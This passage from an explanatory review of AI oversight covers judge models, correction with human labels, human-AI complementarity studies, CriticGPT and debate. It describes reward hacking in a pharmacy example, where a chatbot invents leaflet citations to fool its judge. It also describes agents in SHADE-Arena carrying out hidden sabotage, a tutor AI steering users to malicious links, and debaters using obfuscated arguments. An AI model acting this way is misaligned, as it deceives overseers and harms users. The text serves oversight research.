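The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that mistakes overlapped about as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so using different families helped there.

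Effective votes don't directly measure a panel's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models in the table were right 93.3% of the time on the same questions. The small models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but also many more. Among other panels, *SynthAVE*'s beat every one of its members, while any advantage Kohli's had over its best member was small enough to be chance.

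Agreement among judges is still some evidence that a verdict is right, but it is weaker than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli treated the label chosen by most of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items that divided them.

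### Correcting the score with human labels

The simplest check on a judge is to count how often it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers also use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues' best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

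Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance doesn't seem to explain all of it. If chance agreement were one third, as they suggest, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called ties, so disagreements about ties may account for much of the difference. They also found that judges do better on some tests than others. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench.

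Agreement also hides which kind of mistake the judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. To estimate them, the pharmacy can ask pharmacists to label a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then use a formula from 1978 to correct the judge's score:

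true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. If it reports that 60% of the chatbot's answers are correct, the true rate is:

(0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

A count of 100 answers shows why this works. The judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, for a total of 60 accepted.

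The judge's error depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a second chatbot got 90% of its answers right, the same judge would report only 84%. An evaluator who had learned from the first chatbot to subtract ten points would estimate 74%. The formula gives the right result for both chatbots if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These may change if the second chatbot is related to the judge, because the judge may accept more of that chatbot's wrong answers.

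The corrected score is also less precise than it looks. With 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' method would put the true rate in this example between about 41% and 59%, even if the judge marked a million answers. If the pharmacists labelled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the range would be narrower, about 43% to 57%. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge can also save labour if the pharmacy reuses the same labels to correct many later scores.

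### Training a model on the verdicts

Developers use AI verdicts to train models as well as to test them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, as replacing human preferences with AI-generated feedback. People write a list of principles, and an AI uses them to decide which of two answers is better. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the AI preferred. Some developers train only on comparisons that several judges agree on, but this doesn't remove the mistakes those judges share.

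Training a model on a flawed judge's grades can teach it to exploit the flaw. Suppose the pharmacy's judge accepts wrong answers when they cite a section of the leaflet, even if that section doesn't exist. At first, 15 of the 50 wrong answers contain such a citation. Training rewards the chatbot for those answers, so it invents more citations, and soon 30 of the 50 do. The judge now accepts 75 answers out of 100 instead of 60, but the chatbot is no more accurate.

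This is reward hacking, and it also makes the correction formula inaccurate. The pharmacists measured the judge's specificity as 0.7 before the training, but it has since fallen to 0.4. With the old value, the formula gives a true rate of 75%, so the pharmacy would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had improved. The pharmacy needs new human labels for the trained chatbot's answers.

However, a model doesn't always copy its teacher's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the smaller models were 4.1 points better because they had been prepared for the tasks. After training, the larger models gained 7.4 points and overtook their teachers. They tended to gain more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. But the labels were fixed in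 advance, so the larger models couldn't try new answers and learn which wrong ones the teacher would accept.

### When the human labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct. If pharmacists make the same mistakes as the judge, the correction can make the score less accurate. Suppose the pharmacists also accept the 15 wrong answers that the judge accepted in the original example, so they label 65 answers correct and 35 wrong. The judge accepted 60 of those 65 and rejected the other 35, so it seems to have a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 100%. The formula then raises the score from 60% to 65%, although the true score is 50%.

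Unrelated mistakes also distort the estimate. If the pharmacists mislabel a random 10% of the answers, the judge will look less accurate than it is, with a measured sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 64%. The formula will then put the later chatbot's accuracy at 100%, when it is actually 90%. More labels of the same quality would increase the pharmacy's confidence in this figure but not the figure's accuracy.

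Sometimes experts disagree and nobody can say who is mistaken. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to label 400 pairs of answers and excluded one researcher under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on only 266 pairs. Keeping just those pairs gives cleaner labels but probably removes many of the hardest cases, so the judge may look better than it would in use. Taking a majority vote keeps the hard cases but treats a 55–45 split as if it were unanimous. Where reasonable experts differ, reporting how often the judge agrees with each view would be more informative.

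### Partial labels from several specialists

Sometimes no single expert knows enough to choose the right answer. Yin and colleagues propose asking each specialist a narrower question. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but may be able to say that it isn't a heart condition. They call this a complementary label, a label that identifies a wrong option.

The method uses multiple-choice questions and assigns one specialist to each option. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has a full label, meaning the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator has ruled out one option and can check whether the AI chose it.

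Avoiding one wrong option is easier than finding the right one, so the evaluator has to adjust the score. With K options, the estimated accuracy is:

accuracy = (K − 1) × share of ruled-out options avoided − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Partial labels contain less information than full ones, so the evaluator needs more of them. At 70% accuracy, it takes about 386 partial labels to match the precision of 100 full labels when there are four options, and more than 1,200 when there are ten. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds, which helps when only a few full labels are available. They tested the approach on medical and financial questions, and used the estimated scores to both grade and improve AI agents.

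The specialists still have to be right about their own fields, because the formula multiplies their mistakes. With four options, a one-percentage-point error in the share avoided becomes a three-point error in the estimated accuracy. The evaluator also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. This is often possible for a diagnosis, but usually not for a research plan or a long piece of advice.

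## Do people and AI judge better together than either does alone?

Most experiments find that people judge better with an AI's help than without it, but that the combination does worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A few arrangements do better than either alone. In the best documented one, people and an AI judge separately, and the people's verdicts replace the AI's only where the AI's confidence is low. This raised accuracy by a few percentage points on a fact-checking task but barely raised it on a broader mix of tasks.

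Studies compare a person using AI either with the person alone or with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a bank clerk judges 60% of signatures correctly, a program judges 80% correctly, and the clerk using the program gets 75%. The program has helped the clerk, but the bank would do better with the program alone. Human-AI complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone, would require a score above 80%.

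### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences were expressed in standard deviations so that results on different scales, such as exam marks and error rates, could be compared. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

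When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination scored 0.46 above both, but when the AI did better, the combination scored 0.54 below it.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People with advice would have scored four points higher if they had accepted all of the AI's answers, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This explanation fits both results, but they did not test it.

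The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but this estimate comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Both patterns are discouraging for oversight. An overseer usually chooses from fixed options, such as safe or unsafe, and an AI overseer is often more accurate than the people available to help it.

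Newer AI systems don't clearly make better partners. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. But losses reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they scored 0.35 below the better of the two.

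AI agents found the papers for this second analysis, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models audited a larger sample. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make the same errors, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The result is in the same direction as that of the analysis people did by hand.

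These averages mostly describe systems in which the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, as in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

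Hybridization is one way to divide the work. People and AI judge without seeing each other's answers, and a rule decides whose answer counts for each item. Jain and colleagues tested it on the task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and their majority verdict was the ground truth.

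The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The majority verdict among those became the AI's rating, and the share of those runs that agreed with the majority became its confidence.

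The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also hired 475 people through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and those people were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

With only these totals, a company would use the AI alone. But the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less on 280 of the sentences, and on those it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The gain follows from a short formula:

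gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

280 / 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 0.146 × 10.8 points = 1.6 points

Of the 280 sentences, the AI judged about 169 correctly and people about 200. Those roughly 30 extra correct verdicts, out of 1,918, account for the 1.6-point difference.

People could help an AI that was more accurate than them overall because their accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences doesn't enter the formula. The formula also shows a limit to how much this rule could improve accuracy. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so people had no chance to correct them. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

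Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. Part of the gain may therefore come from fitting the rule to the data, but probably not all of it, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

People might judge the doubtful sentences better with help, but the help available came from the same AI that had done badly on them. The researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, and tested each condition on a separate group of about 72 people. Each assisted group saw a different part of the AI's work: its search results, the quotations it had picked out, its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or some combination of these.

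Only one kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. People who saw the search results and quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence helped people on sentences the AI had judged correctly and hurt them on sentences it had judged wrongly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Where the AI was right, unaided people scored 71.3%, people with the evidence scored 79.3%, and people who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86%. Where the AI was wrong, people with the evidence scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% for unaided people, but for people who also saw the reasoning and verdict, the odds of a correct answer were about half those for unaided people.

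This is over-reliance, because people followed wrong advice and did worse than they would have alone. It also happened when people saw the verdict and a confidence score without any reasoning. Showing only the verdict also lowered accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, but the drop could have been due to chance. Showing people two opposing arguments, in a simple form of debate, neither misled nor helped them.

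The evidence an AI finds can be useful even when its verdict is wrong. For example, an AI might find a newspaper report that a bridge opened in 1932, but misread the sentence it is checking and wrongly label it "accurate". A person who sees only the report can still compare the dates correctly, but may not bother if they also see the label.

Neither warnings nor a bonus solved the problem. The interface included several warnings that the AI's material might mislead people, and a tutorial told them to be critical of it. In one repeat of the experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

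### How much of the gain was practice?

Jain and colleagues then ran another round in which people saw the evidence, with enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The vote was correct on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. By the same formula, this should raise overall accuracy by 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5), or 3.5 points, which apart from rounding gives the reported 91.3%.

This is two points higher than the 89.3% for unaided people, but the evidence may not account for all of the difference. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, while the evidence round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some participants had already had practice.

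In a final round, unaided individuals from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Practice may explain the improvement, since the pool's members had more experience of fact-checking by then. The table shows the overall accuracy after the 280 doubtful sentences were sent to different groups, using majority votes.

| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
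|---|---|
| The AI itself | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first round | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, round open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| Practised people, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised people with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised people with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Practised people with all of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Practised people reached 90.3% without any help, which closed half of the two-point gap. They had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first round, and a vote among fewer people is usually less accurate. With as many ratings as in the first round, they might have closed more of the gap.

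Rounds in which some people had the evidence while others didn't give a fairer estimate of its effect. In the comparison of ten groups, evidence raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences by six points, which would raise overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. In the final round, it added 0.2 points. These estimates are rough, partly because the first is based on individual ratings rather than majority votes. They suggest that the evidence accounts for less than half of the two points, and that the rest comes from practice or a difference in who took part.

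The final round also gives a stronger reason not to show people the AI's verdicts. Practised individuals were right about 74.1% of the doubtful sentences when unaided, but only 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output with its confidence. Bad advice could lower their accuracy more because they had become good at the task. A company would need to retest its reviewers' tools as the reviewers improve, because a display that helps a beginner may make the same person less accurate a few months later.

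Hybridization helped more consistently than any kind of assistance. In every row of the table where people judged the doubtful sentences, the result was better than the AI's alone.

### The same method on other tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried hybridization on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required expert knowledge or a web search, some were puzzles or questions about long documents, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and at least three people answered it too. The researchers set aside one group of questions the AI nearly always got right, used 40% of the rest to set rules for choosing between people and AI, and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

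The AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote 49.9% of the time. The best rule for combining their answers scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The researchers estimate that if the true gain were this size, a study like theirs would have a 5.4% chance of detecting it. That is barely above the 5% chance of a false positive, so the result is compatible with combining them having no benefit here.

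On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so a rule that always trusted whichever was right would have scored about 78%. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain over the AI alone.

The main obstacle was that the questions on which the AI had low confidence were hard for people too. On the 122 test questions for which its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority vote 35.2% of the time. The formula gives a small loss for these figures. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. A confidence score can therefore predict the AI's failures well and still be a poor guide to where people will succeed.

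On the deception questions, the AI's confidence scores did not help identify its wrong answers. A common test of confidence scores is to pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and measure how often the right one has the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The best scores reached about 80% in the broader test, but every version got only about 50% on the deception questions. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't fix this, because if right and wrong answers both have a confidence of 0.9, an adjustment might change both to 0.7 but would not separate them.

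This is unfortunate, because people seemed to have the most to add in detecting deception. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to do something unwise. People judged 83.3% of these correctly and the AI 81.7%, but they noticed different things. People caught a chatbot steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links disguised as learning materials. Xu and colleagues suggest sending cases of social manipulation to people and technical threats to AI. They based this on reading a small number of transcripts, so it still needs a proper test.

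In SHADE-Arena, another set of transcripts, agents do office tasks, and some also carry out a hidden act of sabotage. People were right 42.2% of the time and the AI 57.8%. Both scored below the 67% or so that answering "suspicious" every time would have earned, since 71 of the 106 transcripts were labelled deceptive. The labels may partly explain the low scores. They record whether the sabotage succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed would count as harmless, and a person who flagged the attempt would be marked wrong.

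### Two answers, or a question in pieces

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, in the hope that choosing between them would make people think harder than a single recommendation would. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

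People's accuracy improved mostly on questions the AI had got right, where it rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which the paper calls over-reliance. The problem is milder than in the fact-checking study, because people did no worse on the AI's errors than they did alone. But copying an AI's correct answers adds nothing to a system that already has the AI, and over the full set of 952 questions the best result with this assistance was again 69.3%.

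In the other method, subtask delegation, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones. It answered those it had high confidence in, asked people about the others, and assembled the final answer from the pieces. In tests on tiny samples, this worked fairly well when the pieces were separate facts to look up and badly when everything had to fit together. The majority vote rose from 9 to 11 right out of 20 on questions that required web searches, and from 6 to 10 out of 16 on questions about long stories. On difficult science questions, where the pieces did have to fit together, it fell from 6 to 1 out of 12.

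On the deception questions, it got all 17 wrong, while unaided people had got 9 right. In one transcript, an AI gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model that divided up the work turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so nobody assessed that. The model's choice of subtasks had determined what people could notice. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour instead of the topic of the conversation.

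### More errors to correct, and fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, looked for better conditions for combining human and AI judgement. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' unsafe plans, biased answers and deceptive conversations. People's majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Rishub Jain helped lead this study and the two before it, so the work still lacks a fully independent replication.

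In the study, people had more to offer as a second opinion than another AI did, even though they were slightly less accurate, because their errors overlapped less with the models' errors. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while those of people and either model had a correlation of about 0.41. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the items. A perfect rule for choosing between people and one of the models would have been right 78–79% of the time on the test items, compared with 74.9% for a perfect rule for choosing between the two models.

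These figures probably overstate how much people can improve on an AI's judgments in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. When an AI is right 98% of the time, people can correct at most the other 2%.

Even under these favourable conditions, the rules for choosing between people and AI scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two working alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, adjustment and pairing, and for each one reported whichever rule did best on the test questions, which overstates how well the rules work. Some combinations did better than the better party alone, and others did worse.

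Assistance made people less useful as a check on the AI. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage them from just taking the first. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other version, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

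A company that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have approved of the second tool. Yet the reviewers would now be catching far fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is the reason for having them. On detailed unsafe plans, people's detection rate fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided task. They also became less likely to reject safe plans, so the tools bought fewer false alarms at the price of more misses. (Shi and colleagues caution that they did not set up these comparisons to prove cause and effect.)

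Giving people several answers to choose from did little to help. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% on a set about values. They couldn't see which answer the AI had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the AI wrote a more convincing explanation for that answer.

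Checking an answer after seeing it seems difficult in general. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. The research made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In another, people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Reading its arguments for both possible answers beforehand made them more accurate on questions GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

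### What a gain requires

Replacing an AI's verdict with a person's can correct an error or introduce one. The gain from any rule for when to do this is therefore the share of items on which it corrects an error minus the share on which it introduces one. In the study by Shi and colleagues, using the people's verdict on every item would have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of items and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, for a net loss of 2.8 percentage points. A rule that made half of those corrections and a quarter of those errors would have gained about 2.5 points.

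So people and AI judge better together than either does alone only if they make different errors and some signal shows in advance which items people will judge better. The fact-checking study met both conditions, at least for 280 sentences. In the broader studies, people and AI made different errors, but there was no such signal.

Differences between two partners' errors can also be less useful than they look, because some are due to luck. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, and its partner flips a coin. The coin will be right on about 100 of the AI's 200 errors. Choosing the correct answer whenever either partner gave it would score about 90%, but no rule could do this reliably, because no one can tell from a question how the coin will land. Some of the 8.9% and the 12.7% must be luck, though majority votes and questions with more than two options make lucky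 corrections less likely. Asking the same people again, or a new group, would show how many of the corrections can be repeated.

People also have to reach their verdict before the AI's answer influences them. Otherwise their errors become more like the AI's, and combining the two verdicts helps less, whatever rule is used. The only form of AI help that avoided this was giving people evidence without a verdict, and only in a single task.

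These conditions can disappear as AI improves. A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed encouraging for scalable oversight. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people did worse if they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That is a good strategy, but it works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

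The pharmacy chain could test for all this with a sample of its chatbot's answers. Pharmacists and the AI judge would mark the same 1,000 answers separately, and a senior panel would decide which marks were right. If the judge has low confidence in its marks on 100 answers and gets about 65 of those right, while the pharmacists get about 80 right, sending such answers to the pharmacists should raise overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The chain should confirm this on a new sample, since it chose the rule using the old one. If next year's judge is right on about 85 of the 100 answers where its confidence is lowest, and the pharmacists are still right on about 80, the same rule will lower overall accuracy by half a percentage point.

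## Can AI critics and debates help people find errors they would miss?

AI critics can help people find errors they would miss, at least in short pieces of code. Reviewers who start from an AI critic's list of problems overlook fewer serious bugs than reviewers working alone, though they also report more bugs that don't exist. The evidence for debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, is more mixed. Debate helps most when a debater can produce evidence the judge lacks, and it often adds little when the judge has all the evidence but still can't work out the answer.

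### Testing a method before anyone needs it

Methods for overseeing AI systems that are better than experts are hard to test, because nobody can mark the results. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then use the AI, together with the oversight method under test, to produce the best answers they can without expert help. Experts mark the answers only at the end.

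*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* gives the example of people with no medical training trying to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or textbook. They are in the position everyone will be in if AI outperforms the experts, except that doctors can still catch their mistakes. If a method keeps working on the first attempt, before any expert has checked the answers, that is some reason to trust it where no expert can check them. It is not a guarantee, since a future system may mislead people in ways that today's systems do not.

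Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using questions with known answers in place of the experts. Participants oversaw a language model only by chatting with it. Some answered questions from a test called MMLU, and others had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
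| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, feedback that nobody overseeing a superhuman system would have.

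On the exam questions, people could have gained this much just by accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own, as Recchia and colleagues suspect they did. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%. If they replace their guesses with the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, they will score about 76%, which is almost exactly what the participants got. (This assumes that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the others, which may be too generous.)

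The same strategy wouldn't have worked on the stories, which nobody had time to read. Some participants instead asked the model to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked at it themselves. That is closer to the checking that oversight needs.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people with little programming knowledge who direct an AI that writes software.

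### Training a critic on planted bugs

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues, describes an early OpenAI model that critiqued summaries. The model helped people find more flaws of every severity, though the largest increase was in minor ones, and the work took about as long as it did without the model.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, then trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Critiques are hard for people to grade, because a rater may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or what the critique has missed. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. The contractors could also run an existing critic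 on the code, and had instructions to check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries.

The contractor then compared three AI critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it was overall. CriticGPT was then trained on these ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a second model predicting how people would rate each new critique.

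In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "/safedir2".

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the AI's to the contractors' 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved. The researchers expect that some people could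 still beat the model.

Neither test quite shows that a critic finds errors people would miss in practice. The planted bugs resembled the ones CriticGPT had trained on, and people had already caught all the natural errors. A third test, which comes closer, ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

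The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and a convincing but false criticism could also have lowered a rating. Still, the critic evidently led people to many problems that the first reviewer had overlooked.

### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A critique with more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues made this adjustable. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score:

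score = predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how long it takes to dismiss a false one. Suppose a critic finds six of a program's ten bugs and invents two others, while on a higher setting it finds eight and invents twelve. If each false bug takes ten minutes to rule out, the higher setting adds 100 minutes of work to find two more real bugs. That would be worthwhile for a bank's payment system, but might not be for a hobby website.

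McAleese and colleagues also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. The contractors often kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The teams reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than CriticGPT did, though still more than contractors alone. For a given number of such problems, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT on any setting.

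This is a real gain, but people mostly removed the critic's mistakes and seldom found bugs it had missed. The code samples were also short, and the researchers did not test whether a model trained on the improved ratings would write better code, which was the purpose of improving them. They warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own into the ratings.

AI critics might become more or less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics.

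### Two models argue and a judge decides

A reviewer may be unable to tell which of the errors an AI critic reports are real. Debate adds an opposing model that is rewarded for exposing the false ones. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks a winner. Because one model can win only if the other loses, training should teach each to point out the other's mistakes.

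Suppose two models disagree about who inherits a house under a long, complicated will. One quotes a clause that leaves it to the daughter, and the other quotes a later amendment that leaves it to the nephew. The judge now needs to read only two passages and their dates instead of the whole will.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei base the debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false argument usually has a weak step, and the opponent only has to find one. If the claim holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth.

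The claim could fail if a debater makes a false argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't show the judge where it goes wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, leaves to future work whether such arguments become an obstacle on harder questions. Debaters might also learn to exploit a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

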